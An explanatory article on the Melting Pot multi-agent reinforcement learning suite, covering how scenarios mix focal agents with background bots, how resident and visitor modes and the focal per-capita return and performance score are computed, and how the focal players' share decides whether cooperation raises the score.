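# Resident mode, visitor mode and focal per-capita return in Melting Pot

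## How Melting Pot tests agents among strangers

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games for testing artificial agents alongside bots they have not encountered before. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 games and about 85 tests. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which released a larger second version in 2022.

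The agents learn by reinforcement learning, without being told the rules of their game. Each agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent has observed so far. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learners, each with its own reward, into one world. Every agent is then part of the others' surroundings, so if one changes its behaviour, the best reply for the rest may change too.

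Developers commonly train such agents by self-play, in which the agents practise with one another or with copies of themselves. Self-play is convenient because it needs no outside partners, but a group can keep improving at playing with itself while learning very little about anyone else. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers who never measure performance with new partners may mistake this for progress.

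One of the simplest games in the suite makes the trouble visible. In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, eight players gather resources of three colours, and two players who meet earn a reward if they have gathered the same colour. No colour is better than another, so a group that trains together only has to settle into a habit. Agents that Leibo and colleagues trained with A3C, an off-the-shelf learning algorithm, earned 4.4 points each per episode among themselves. When one of them joined seven bots that all gathered the second colour, it earned 1.1. The task was not out of reach, since an agent that had trained directly with those seven bots earned 3.2. (A player acting at random got 0.1.)

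### The same world with different company

Each new test environment for a single agent takes about as much labour to build as a new computer game, which has held back attempts to test reinforcement learning on new environments the way image recognition is tested on new images. With several agents, researchers can create a new test with less work by keeping the environment and changing the other players. Game theorists had long done something similar by hand, in tournaments where research groups each submitted a strategy, such as those Robert Axelrod described in 1984. Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce the opponents and partners, and summarised the method as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario".

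The substrate is the game world without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. The test draws its background players from a set of bots called the background population. The focal players are the agents under test, and they come from the focal population, the set of policies that a research group has trained. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and sets the number of focal and background players. Agapiou and colleagues trace the suite's name to this mixing of two populations, which they compare to people of different cultures immigrating to the same place.

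A research group may train agents on the substrate for any length of time and by any method. During training, it may give agents the observations and rewards of their fellow players, but this information is not available in the test, so a policy that relies on it will do badly. The group may not train agents with the bots, which are held back until the test, like the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

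Learning also stops when the test begins. An agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy may depend on the whole history of an episode, and this is the only way it can find out what kind of players it is with. In most substrates it sees only a window of 11 by 11 squares, which reaches nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side.

By the time of the test, the agents have had unlimited practice on the map, and only the other players are unfamiliar. In *Melting Pot*, the post that launched DeepMind's suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways the world can differ from training. The physical surroundings may change, as when a car meets new weather or light, or the behaviour of other individuals may change. Researchers had studied the second kind of change far less, and Melting Pot is meant to isolate it. A fall in score between training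 and test does not prove that the agents failed to adapt, because some bots would lower any group's score. For example, three bots that eat and never work leave less for the other four players, however skilled those four are.

The number of strangers matters as much as their behavior. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that trains a fleet of self-driving cars, each of which will make its own decisions on the road. The company cannot know in advance what share of traffic its fleet will make up. Its cars may be a few among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or they may sell so well that they soon form the majority. The share can also change from one day to the next, for example if a competitor recalls its product or a new law forbids people to drive. Pushing into every gap might work well for one car as long as everyone around it brakes, but it might jam the road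 once most cars do it.

Developers need agents that can cope with being in the majority or the minority, with partners they never met in training, and with situations where everyone behaves like them. Melting Pot has scenarios where the focal players outnumber the background players (resident mode) and scenarios where they are outnumbered (visitor mode). The main score in both modes is the average return of the focal players alone.

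### Three of the games

The launch post also uses cars to illustrate a social dilemma, in which an action that benefits each individual leaves everyone worse off when they all take it. Each car has an incentive to get its own passenger home as fast as possible, but if all of them act on it, the road clogs and everyone arrives late. Not every game in the suite is a social dilemma. Some are pure contests, others reward only coordination, and the number of players ranges from two to sixteen. The three games below matter most for the difference between the modes. Their rules come from the 2021 version unless otherwise noted.

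**Clean Up** has seven players, an orchard and a river. A player earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and past a certain level apples stop growing altogether. Any player can clean the river, but the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so a player must leave the orchard to clean and can't collect apples while there. All seven players can collect the apples that grow as a result. Having two players clean at once is usually most efficient, because one alone cannot keep up a high rate of growth and a third adds little. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

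In the short term, each player does best by staying among the trees while someone else goes to the river. If all seven stay there, the apples soon run out. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding, and of the games in the suite, Clean Up shows it most clearly.

**Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix** adapts a classic two-person game to a map with eight players, who walk around collecting green "cooperate" resources and red "defect" resources. Each player can see its own stock but not the others', though it can watch what they pick up and tell them apart by colour. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, both receive rewards that depend on their two stocks. Two pure cooperators get 3 each, and two pure defectors get 1 each. If a pure defector meets a pure cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

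Most stocks are mixed, and the payment then goes by proportions. Let *g* be the share of green in a player's own stock and *h* the share in its partner's. Weighting the four possible payments by these shares gives

reward = 3*gh* + 0·*g*(1 − *h*) + 4(1 − *g*)*h* + 1·(1 − *g*)(1 − *h*) = 1 + 3*h* − *g*.

Switching from all red to all green resources lowers a player's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. If a player with three green resources and one red meets a pure cooperator, the player earns 3.25 and the cooperator earns 2.25.

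The 2021 rules add a second penalty. After an encounter, the player with the lower reward leaves the game for 200 steps and loses its stock, while the other keeps its stock and plays on. Under the formula above, the player with the larger share of green always gets the lower reward, so the more cooperative player leaves. If the shares are equal, the player that was hit leaves. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and has about four rounds of gathering and meeting, so a 200-step absence is a substantial loss. A player that cooperates with a defector therefore loses more than the payoff matrix shows.

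In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues raised the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 5, which doubles the gain over cooperating. But both players now leave the game for 50 steps after each encounter and lose what they had gathered. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the game has the same name in both.

In **Territory: Rooms**, nine players start in separate rooms whose walls are made of resources. A player claims a resource by touching it or firing a claiming beam at it, which turns it the player's colour. After 100 steps the resource becomes active and gives its owner a reward at random, on average once every 100 steps. Claiming more resources therefore brings more reward, but an obvious peaceful division is for each player to keep to the room they started in.

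The players also have a weapon. Two shots destroy a resource for good and open a way through the wall. One shot removes a player until the end of the episode, and others can then take everything it had claimed. (In version 2.0 it takes two hits to remove a player, and a claim becomes active after 25 steps.) An invader gains a chance at a large income and destroys some of the common stock on the way in. It also leaves its own room unguarded, which gives its neighbours a reason to invade in turn, and the conflict can spread across the map. In the other two games a player that leaves comes back after a while, so a group has time to recover from a bad start, which it may not have in this game.

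### How the bots are made

The strangers in these games are mostly trained neural networks too, and Leibo and colleagues describe three steps in making them. A designer first decides how the bot should behave. The substrate registers events, such as one player hitting another or eating an apple, and the designer can reward the bot for any of them. A bot rewarded in training for cleaning the river becomes a cleaner, regardless of how cleaning affects its reward under the normal rules. Learning this way is far easier than it is for the focal agents, which have only the pixels on their screen and the game's own reward to go by.

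Some characters need more than one reward. A bot that cleans only while others are cleaning needs two behaviours and a rule for switching between them. To build such a bot, which they call a puppet, the designers first train one network to follow goals. They switch the goal at random intervals during training and reward the network for doing whatever the current goal requires. Then they add a short script, in ordinary code, of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour".

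Bots whose behavior depends on what other players do are reciprocators. In one 2021 scenario of Clean Up, the bot cleans as long as at least one other player is cleaning, and otherwise tries to eat. A stricter bot requires two others to be cleaning. Version 2.0 raised these thresholds to two and three. Another bot alternates between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, regardless of what the others do. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, some reciprocators cooperate by collecting green resources until partners have defected on them twice. They then defect on everyone for the rest of the episode, including players who never defected on them.

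The second step is training the bots, which is difficult because they must also work with focal agents from research groups the designers will never meet. The designers therefore train them alongside a mix of other bots, including some that learn from the game's normal reward and are likely to end up resembling the agents under test. Training partners can also shape a bot's behavior even when the bot itself gets no special reward. The aggressive bots in Territory: Rooms became aggressive because they trained alongside others that were rewarded for extremely destructive shooting.

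In the third step, the designers check each candidate by having it play 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some familiar to it and some not, and they reject it if it does not do what they trained it to do. Because this test is modest and takes place among bots, a scenario's description is best read as what its designers intended. For example, a bot described as a pure cooperator will mostly cooperate. The bots also aren't people, whereas the manufacturer in the car example would have to account for human drivers.

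Some scenarios have also contained mistakes. Version 2.0 replaced every substrate, bot and scenario from the first release and expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In June 2024 the maintainers added the scenarios from a 2023 contest, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the project's release notes, records two errors among them. Release 2.4.0, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 19 December 2024, corrected a Clean Up scenario that ran with the wrong puppet and deleted a Territory: Rooms scenario that was identical to another one.

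## How the focal per-capita return is computed

Melting Pot scores every scenario with the same calculation. Let *N* be the number of players in the substrate. The configuration vector *c* has *N* entries, where *c*ᵢ is 1 if slot *i* belongs to a focal player and 0 if it belongs to a background player. The number of focal players, *m*, is the number of ones in *c*. In scenario 0 of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, one focal agent joins seven bots that mostly cooperate, so *N* = 8, *m* = 1 and *c* = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

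The test then fills the slots. In mathematical terms a population is a probability distribution over policies, so the focal population *f* gives each of its policies some chance of selection, and the background population *g* does the same for the bots. The test draws a policy from *f* for every slot marked 1 and from *g* for every slot marked 0, and no draw depends on any other. Leibo and colleagues write the distribution for slot *i* as

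*h*ᵢ(π) = *f*(π)^*c*ᵢ · *g*(π)^(1 − *c*ᵢ),

where π is a policy. This is just a switch. Since a number to the power 0 is 1, the expression reduces to *f*(π) in a focal slot and to *g*(π) in a background slot.

The players then play an episode, and *R*ᵢ is the total reward that player *i* collects in it. The focal per-capita return is

(1/*m*) · Σ *c*ᵢ · E[*R*ᵢ],

where the sum runs over all *N* players. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over everything that chance decides: which policies the test draws, which actions those policies pick, and random events in the game. Multiplying by *c*ᵢ drops the bots' returns from the sum, and dividing by *m* instead of *N* gives an average per focal player.

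Suppose three focal players in Clean Up collect 300, 240 and 60 apples while four bots collect 10 each. The focal per-capita return for that episode is 600/3 = 200. The calculation leaves out the bots' apples because the designers wanted a simple measure for comparing learning algorithms, so the return would still be 200 if the bots had collected 100 apples each, or none. It would also be 200 if one focal player had collected all 600 apples and the other two nothing.

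An apple adds the same amount to the focal per-capita return whether a player eats it on the first step or the last. Training usually gives later rewards less weight. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents with a discount rate of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. An agent that harvests apples quickly instead of cleaning the river may therefore be doing what its training favoured, and still lose points over a 1,000-step episode.

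Testers have to estimate the expected value by playing many episodes. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of the 2023 contest evaluated early submissions over 4 episodes and final ones over 80. This increase cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5.

Because the bots do not learn during the test, they become part of the environment. Averaging the rules of the game over everything the bots might do turns the *N*-player substrate into a game with only *m* players. A reciprocator starting to defect is then a change in the state of the world, just as a river filling with pollution is. With a single focal player, the scenario is formally an ordinary single-agent learning problem. With several, each must still account for what the others do, so a social dilemma among them can remain.

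### Head counts and modes

The mode of a scenario depends only on whether *m* is larger or smaller than the number of bots. In Clean Up, scenario 1 is in resident mode because it has four focal players and three bots, which eat apples and never clean, while scenario 0 is in visitor mode because it has three focal players and four bots, which clean and rarely eat. If the numbers are equal, Leibo and colleagues call the scenario half-and-half. In scenario 3 of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, for example, four focal players meet four bots that look for partners they have seen collecting green "cooperate" resources.

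Visitor scenarios can have more than one focal player, and resident scenarios can have only a small focal majority. In Clean Up, three of the seven players (43%) are focal in the visitor scenario and four (57%) in the resident one. In Prisoner's Dilemma scenario 0, the visitor is the only focal player among eight, while in some resident scenarios of Commons Harvest, another game about apples, fourteen of the sixteen players are focal.

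The two Clean Up scenarios also have opposite kinds of bot, so a difference in score between them is weak evidence of the effect of the head count. Prisoner's Dilemma allows a better comparison because scenarios 0 and 1 both use cooperative bots. Scenario 0 has one focal player and seven bots, and scenario 1 has six focal players and two bots. Territory: Rooms has a similar pair. Its first scenario has eight focal players and one aggressive bot, and its second has one focal player and eight aggressive bots.

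Leibo and colleagues intend resident scenarios mainly to test whether the focal group's way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. Visitor scenarios often test whether an individual can recognise the majority's conventions and act accordingly. Neither purpose is part of the definition, and a visitor scenario can also reward taking advantage of the majority.

The definitions in the contest paper by Trivedi and colleagues contain two misprints. The paper gives the same condition for both modes, with focal players outnumbering bots in each. Its formula also sums over the first *m* players instead of all *N*, which gives the right answer only if the focal players occupy the first *m* slots.

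### Independent draws and the division of labour

For their 2021 experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained as many agents on each substrate as it has players. Every agent took part in every training episode, as exactly one player. In the test, the researchers filled each focal slot by picking one of these agents uniformly at random, independently of the other slots, so the same agent could fill two slots while another did not appear at all.

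This makes a fixed division of labour unreliable. Suppose seven agents have trained together in Clean Up, and two of them always clean while the other five always eat. Every training episode then has the ideal two cleaners. In scenario 1, the test draws four focal players from this group, and each draw has a 2 in 7 chance of producing a cleaner. The probabilities are as follows:

| Cleaners among the four focal players | Share of episodes |
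|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| One | 42% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three or four | 7% |

The bots in this scenario never clean, so in about a quarter of the episodes nobody does, and the orchard stops producing apples. In another 42%, only one player cleans. When the same population plays scenario 0, the bots already clean, so any specialist cleaner among the focal players adds almost nothing to the average.

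Leibo and colleagues say they penalise this kind of specialisation deliberately. Focal players can still divide the work, but they must do so during the episode, by watching the others and taking on whatever is missing. A population of generalists can do this with any four of its members. Where specialists are needed, the population should contain enough spare ones that a random draw will usually include them. Leibo and colleagues also have a universalization mode, which fills every slot with copies of a single policy and so reveals specialists directly.

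One argument against the rule is that specialisation can make a group more productive. A company that runs a fleet of cars, for example, could decide which of them do which job. Melting Pot rules out that kind of planning, so a low score may come from an unlucky mix of specialists who would have cooperated well in their usual team. But the company cannot count on having the whole team on any given road, and the rule suits that situation. Trivedi and colleagues likewise recommend for Clean Up that every individual spend some time helping and some time collecting rewards.

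The first release of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players have the same observations and actions. In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues added roles to allow for differences between players that are part of the game itself. A player's role can affect what it sees, what it can do and what it is rewarded for. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours, and berries ripen faster when more of the field is planted in a single colour. By default, eight players have a role that earns them 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight earn 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

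When players have roles, a substrate factory replaces the single fixed substrate. The factory is a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game with one player for each. The focal population becomes a distribution that depends on the role, *f*(π | *r*), so a slot for a red-preferring player can only go to a policy meant for that role. Draws within each role are still independent, and one agent can still fill several slots.

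Research groups can use the factory freely in training, but they do not know which roles, how many focal players or which bots a scenario will use. For instance, in one Allelopathic Harvest scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that mostly plant green, and in another the twelve bots mostly plant red. The score is still a simple average over the focal players, so if their roles have different chances of earning reward, it does not show which roles did well.

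### From raw returns to the performance score

Raw returns are hard to compare across games. In the 2021 results, agents earned hundreds of points in some Clean Up scenarios but less than 1 point in every scenario of Running with Scissors in the Matrix, a version of rock-paper-scissors. In King of the Hill, where two teams fight over a central area, returns ranged from about −990 to 628. A plain average of raw returns across games would depend almost entirely on the games with the largest numbers.

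Leibo and colleagues therefore rescaled the returns within each scenario:

performance score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

The lowest and highest values come from the set of agents being compared, so the worst agent always gets 0 and the best gets 1. This set contained two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and OPRE, an algorithm for games with several players. Each had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and usually also a prosocial version, which learned from the average reward of all players in training.

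Melting Pot includes two special agents as rough bounds on focal per-capita return. The random agent picks every action with equal probability. The exploiter is an A3C agent trained directly on a single test scenario, with the bots that the other agents meet only in the test. It learns only from its own reward and trains for up to a billion steps, as long as the other agents train on the substrate. In version 2.0, some exploiters use OPRE instead of A3C.

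In Prisoner's Dilemma scenario 0, with one visitor among seven cooperators, the random agent earned 1.9 and the exploiter 55.7. Selfish A3C earned 30.9, so its performance score is

(30.9 − 1.9) / (55.7 − 1.9) = 29.0 / 53.8 ≈ 0.54.

Its score was a little more than halfway between that of an agent acting at random and that of an agent trained with these bots. This figure comes from a single training run, because the 2021 experiments used one run per algorithm and game. Agapiou and colleagues later used three.

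The same calculation for scenario 1, where six focal players meet two cooperative bots, gives a very different picture:

| Agent | Return, one visitor | Score, one visitor | Return, six residents | Score, six residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Selfish A3C | 30.9 | 0.54 | 10.7 | 0.74 |
| Prosocial A3C | 5.7 | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.99 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 6.0 | 0.08 | 13.8 | 1 |
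| Exploiter | 55.7 | 1 | 11.5 | 0.81 |

Selfish A3C earned almost three times as much in visitor mode as in resident mode, but its performance score was lower. The two scores are measured against different values, 55.7 points for the visitor and 13.8 for the residents. A performance score therefore shows where an agent stands among the agents tested in the same scenario, and adding or removing an agent can change it. Without the exploiter, selfish A3C would have had the highest return among the visitors and a score of 1.

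AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told participants in its *Evaluation Score Update* that the leaderboard had used the wrong scaling. It had fixed the random agent at 0 and the exploiter at 1, whereas the version 2.0 rule gives 0 to the baseline with the lowest return and 1 to the one with the highest. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the high score* that a submission scoring above 1 on the corrected scale did better than the best baseline, and one scoring below 0 did worse than the worst.

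AIcrowd expected the numbers to change but not the ranking. Within one scenario, the ranking stays the same as long as the exploiter beats the random agent, because rescaling then keeps the order. The ranking by average over several scenarios can change, because the bounds determine how much each scenario counts. Suppose team A earns 40 points in one scenario and 5 in another, while team B earns 20 and 9. If the scales run from 0 to 50 and from 0 to 10, both teams average 0.65. If the top of the second scale is 20 instead, team A leads by 0.53 to 0.43, and if it is 8, team B leads by 0.76 to 0.71.

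### When the bounds fail

Other algorithms often outscore the exploiter, even though it trained on the test scenario itself. Scenario 1 of Clean Up, which has four focal players and three bots that only eat, shows one reason. The exploiters there are four learners that each pursue their own reward, and all of them depend on somebody cleaning the river. In 2021 they earned 0.0 points each, as did the three selfish algorithms, while prosocial V-MPO earned 28.4. Training on the scenario had familiarised the exploiters with the bots but had not removed the dilemma among the four focal players. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might give a better upper bound in such games.

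A performance score of 1 is weak evidence of good play in that scenario. Prosocial V-MPO scores 1 with 28.4 points per player, although the same agents earned 188.6 each when they played among themselves. The free-riding bots account for part of that gap, but there is no evidence that 28.4 is close to the best possible result.

Exploiters can also fail because the bots are too strong. In scenario 1 of King of the Hill, the exploiter earned −991.1, slightly less than the random agent's −990.6, while V-MPO earned 627.8. An untrained agent facing a skilled team loses nearly all the time and gets little indication of what would work better. In self-play, its opponents begin equally unskilled and improve along with it. If the random agent's return had been set to 0 and the exploiter's to 1, V-MPO would have scored about −3,200 despite winning. Using the lowest and highest returns instead avoids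 this problem, but V-MPO then scores 1 only because no agent in the comparison did better.

Agapiou and colleagues list the version 2.0 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. They warn that the other agents' performance scores look artificially high in these scenarios, which include scenario 1 of Clean Up and ten from other games. Five Running with Scissors scenarios came off the list after the researchers replaced the exploiter with one that used OPRE. The remaining scenarios are a small part of the suite, but they include one of the main tests of whether residents can maintain a public good among free riders.

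The lower bound can fall below the random agent's return. In Collaborative Cooking: Passable, one focal agent joined three bots that could prepare the dishes without help. The random agent earned 247.8, selfish V-MPO 161.5 and the exploiter 268.0, so the random agent's performance score was 0.81. Agapiou and colleagues also found that, in version 2.0, the random agent did better than every other agent in scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking. They attribute this to the random agent staying out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

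In the two-player game Coins, the random agent distorts the scale in the opposite direction. Players who cooperate earn large positive returns, players who defect on each other earn about zero, and the random agent earns a large negative return. If the random agent earns −100 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that never cooperates and earns zero has a performance score of 100/110, or 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues found scores inflated this way in every Coins scenario. When they watched the agents play, they saw that none of the algorithms had learned to cooperate.

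Even when an exploiter works as intended, what a high score means depends on how the exploiter earns its return. In some visitor scenarios, it only has to do what its hosts do. In Pure Coordination, for example, it gathers the same colour as its hosts, which benefits them too. Where the hosts cooperate unconditionally, the most profitable response is usually to take advantage of them. Leibo and colleagues say that a rational visitor in Prisoner's Dilemma scenario 0 should exploit the seven cooperators by collecting red "defect" resources. For scenario 0 of Clean Up, they say the right choice is to eat apples and leave the cleaning to the bots.

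The exploiter trains to maximise its own return in the test scenario, and its result sets the top of the scale, a score of 1, in both scenarios. In the Clean Up scenario it earned 722.6, nearly twice the 380.3 earned by the best of the other agents. A visitor that spent half its time helping at the river would probably collect fewer apples and score further below 1, even if the whole group did well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, prosocial A3C scored 0.07, barely above random play, but a score of 1 there is the return of an agent that had trained with the same seven cooperators.

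## Why the share of tested players decides whether cooperation pays

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, prosocial A3C had a performance score of 0.07 as a lone visitor and 0.99 in a group of six residents, with cooperative bots both times. Much of this difference probably comes from how the focal score counts the losses and gains from cooperating. A simpler game, which is not one of Melting Pot's substrates, illustrates this.

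### A linear public-goods game

Each of *N* players decides whether to contribute. Each contributor gives up 1 point and produces *r* points, which all *N* players share equally, whether or not they contributed. If *C* players contribute, everyone receives *rC*/*N* points.

Economists call *r*/*N* the marginal per-capita return. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines it as the ratio of benefit to cost for a person who moves one token from a private account to a group account. It is a property of the game, whereas the focal per-capita return is a score. If *r*/*N* is below 1, a player always earns more by keeping the token. But if *r* is above 1, the group earns more when everybody contributes. The game is therefore a social dilemma when *r* lies between 1 and *N*, the condition that *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of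 reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) gives for the standard laboratory version.

Now let *m* of the players be focal, and let *b* of the bots contribute whatever happens. If no focal player contributes, each of them receives *rb*/*N*. If all of them do, each receives *r*(*b* + *m*)/*N* and pays 1. The focal per-capita return changes by

*r* · *m*/*N* − 1,

so cooperation raises the score only if *m*/*N* is greater than 1/*r*. The focal players pay the whole cost of their contributions, and all of it counts. Only the fraction *m*/*N* of the benefit counts, because the rest goes to the bots.

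With a single focal player the condition becomes *r*/*N* > 1, which is the test a selfish player would apply. When every player is focal it becomes *r* > 1, the test for whether total earnings rise. Scenarios with several focal players and some bots fall between the two. For seven players, as in Clean Up, and *r* = 2, the changes are:

| Focal players | Change in focal per-capita return if all of them contribute |
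|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 |
| 2 | −0.43 |
| 3 | −0.14 |
| 4 | +0.14 |
| 5 | +0.43 |
| 6 | +0.71 |
| 7 | +1.00 |

Three visitors lose 0.14 points each by contributing, even though the four bots gain 0.86 each and the seven players together gain 3. Four residents gain 0.14 each by contributing. Over one scenario of each kind, a policy that always contributes therefore scores the same as one that never does.

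That link depends on *r* being 2. The boundary between the modes is at half the players, while cooperation starts to pay when the tested players' share reaches 1/*r*. If *r* is 3, even three visitors gain 0.29 each by contributing. If *r* is 1.5, four residents lose 0.14 each despite being the majority. For any two scenarios with *m* and *N* − *m* tested players, the changes in per-capita return from contributing add up to *r* − 2.

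The number of unconditionally generous bots, *b*, dropped out of the calculation because these bots raise any focal population's score by the same amount whether or not its members contribute.

A similar calculation applies to the 2021 payoffs of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. Switching from all red to all green resources lowers a player's own reward by 1 point per encounter and raises the partner's by 3. If players met at random, a focal player's partner would also be focal with probability (*m* − 1)/(*N* − 1). If all focal players switched to green, their average reward would therefore change by 3(*m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − 1 points per encounter. With eight players, the change is −1 for a lone visitor and +1.14 for six residents, and it becomes positive once at least four players are focal. The real game also lets players choose whom to approach and removes the one with the lower reward,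 so these numbers are a guide to the direction of the incentive, not its size.

### The focal group as a coalition

The economist Thomas Schelling reached the same threshold by asking how many people in a group where nobody cooperates must start cooperating before they are better off than they were. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) treats this number as a key property of a dilemma with many players, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls it the minimum viable coalition size. In the linear game it is the first whole number above *N*/*r*, which is four in the example. The members of such a coalition gain by cooperating, though anyone who stays out gains more.

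In the standard laboratory game, four people have 20 tokens each and *r* is 1.6. If two contribute everything and the others nothing, each contributor gets back 16 tokens and loses 4. If three contribute everything, each gets back 24 and gains 4.

Whether the threshold is better expressed as a share or a head count depends on how *r* changes with group size. Isaac and colleagues tested some groups of 4 to 100 people at the same marginal per-capita return, 0.30. Four contributors get back more than they contribute in any of these groups, but they make up all of the smallest group and 4% of the largest. Because the per-capita return is fixed, *r* rises with group size, from 1.2 to 30. Within one Melting Pot substrate, *N* is usually fixed, so the share and the head count are equivalent.

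Schelling also considered what happens when everyone belongs to one of two coalitions and each chooses as a bloc. If the coalitions differ in size, the larger may do best by cooperating whatever the smaller does, while the smaller does best by not cooperating. The linear game with groups of four and three is such a case:

| | The three contribute | The three do not |
|---|---|---|
| The four contribute | Everyone gets 1 | The four get 0.14, the three 1.14 |
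| The four do not | The four get 0.86, the three −0.14 | Everyone gets 0 |

Whatever the other group does, the four players are better off contributing and the three are better off holding back. The same focal population, with the same policies, can be the group of four in one scenario and the group of three in another.

Unlike Schelling's coalitions, focal players have no contract, rule or other means of making each other comply. The test adds up their returns afterwards, but during the episode each player acts on its own policy.

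### Bots that respond

Visitors can gain from cooperation if it changes what the bots do. Suppose there is one visitor, and *k* of the bots contribute only if the visitor does. Contributing then adds 1 + *k* contributions to the pot while the visitor pays for one, so it pays when

*r*(1 + *k*)/*N* > 1.

With seven players and *r* = 2, the visitor still loses 0.14 if two of the bots are conditional, but gains 0.14 if three are. If all six are conditional, the visitor gains 1 point, as much as it would if all seven players were focal. With *m* focal players acting together, the condition becomes (*m* + *k*)/*N* > 1/*r*. A conditional bot therefore has the same effect on the threshold as one more focal player.

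*k* counts only the bots whose contributions depend on the visitor's. It includes a bot that stops contributing after a defection, but not one that contributes regardless, however cooperative it is. When bots respond late or unreliably, *k* is the expected number of extra bot contributions for each contribution the visitor makes. Six bots that each respond with a probability of one half count as three. Three bots that respond for only half the episode count as 1.5, which is too few to make cooperation worthwhile.

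Bots that require more than one partner create a different problem, one of coordination. Some reciprocators in version 2.0 of Clean Up start cleaning only when at least two others do. In the linear game with two visitors and five bots that follow this rule, both visitors get 0 if neither contributes. If both contribute, the bots do too, and both visitors get 1. A visitor that contributes alone gets −0.71, while the other gets 0.29. Each visitor therefore gains by contributing if the other does, so even selfish visitors would want to cooperate if each could count on the other.

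The two conditions also show that a visitor needs to find out whether the bots are generous or reciprocate. It can free ride among generous bots without reducing its own return, but among reciprocators free riding may lose it far more than contributing would. The two kinds of bot can look identical while everyone is cooperating, so the visitor may have to defect to tell them apart. If a bot never forgives, that defection can greatly reduce the visitor's return.

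### Thresholds and saturation

Clean Up has no fixed *r*. Researchers describe the incentives in such games with a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. Let *R*c(*n*) and *R*d(*n*) be the average returns of cooperators and defectors when *n* players cooperate. A single player compares *R*c(ℓ + 1) with *R*d(ℓ) when ℓ of the others cooperate.

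*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses these two curves to define a social dilemma in a game that unfolds over time. Universal cooperation must be better than both universal defection and cooperating while others defect. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating in at least one of two cases: when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The linear game has both fear and greed.

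The focal score calls for another comparison on the same diagram. If *b* bots cooperate regardless and all *m* focal players either cooperate or defect, cooperation raises the score when

*R*c(*b* + *m*) > *R*d(*b*).

In the linear game, this reduces to the condition on *m*/*N*. In other games, payoffs are nonlinear, so the number of cooperating bots also matters.

To draw the curves, researchers have to train policies that count as cooperation and defection. For a five-player version of Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward. In *SocialJax*, a set of faster games derived mainly from Melting Pot, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained cooperators with a common reward and defectors with individual rewards, then averaged the returns over 30 episodes. A diagram made this way describes only those policies, and a more skilful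 cooperator could move the curves.

In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three players cooperate. Below that number, *R*d is practically zero. Three visitors among bots that never clean would therefore gain by cooperating, although they would lose by it in the linear game. A player who cleans mainly gives up the apples it could have collected in the meantime, and there are none to collect while the river is fully polluted. One or two visitors among the same bots would achieve nothing. But if two bots were already cooperating, a single visitor could make apples grow by joining them, and even a selfish visitor would gain from doing so.

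Once enough players are cleaning, the incentive reverses, and a player gets more reward by staying in the orchard. Guo and colleagues found this incentive, called greed, in Clean Up. In Melting Pot's own version, two cleaners are usually enough, so visitors that join four cleaning bots add little by helping, and would still add little if there were more visitors.

The best number of contributors can also lie between none and all. Schelling's example is vaccination, where the benefit of one more vaccinated person shrinks as coverage rises, but the risk to that person stays the same. Someone then has to decide who goes unvaccinated, and Schelling suggests taking turns or choosing at random, among other solutions. In the linear game, each additional focal contributor changes the focal average by the same amount, (*rm*/*N* − 1)/*m*, so the best focal population either always contributes or never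 does.

### What the agents cannot see

All these calculations use *m*, which the agents do not know. Nothing on an agent's screen identifies the other focal players. In the example with *r* = 2, a policy that contributed among four residents and held back among three visitors would average 0.07 points more than either fixed policy. It would have to infer its situation from the other players' behaviour, and a generous bot can look exactly like a cooperative member of its own population.

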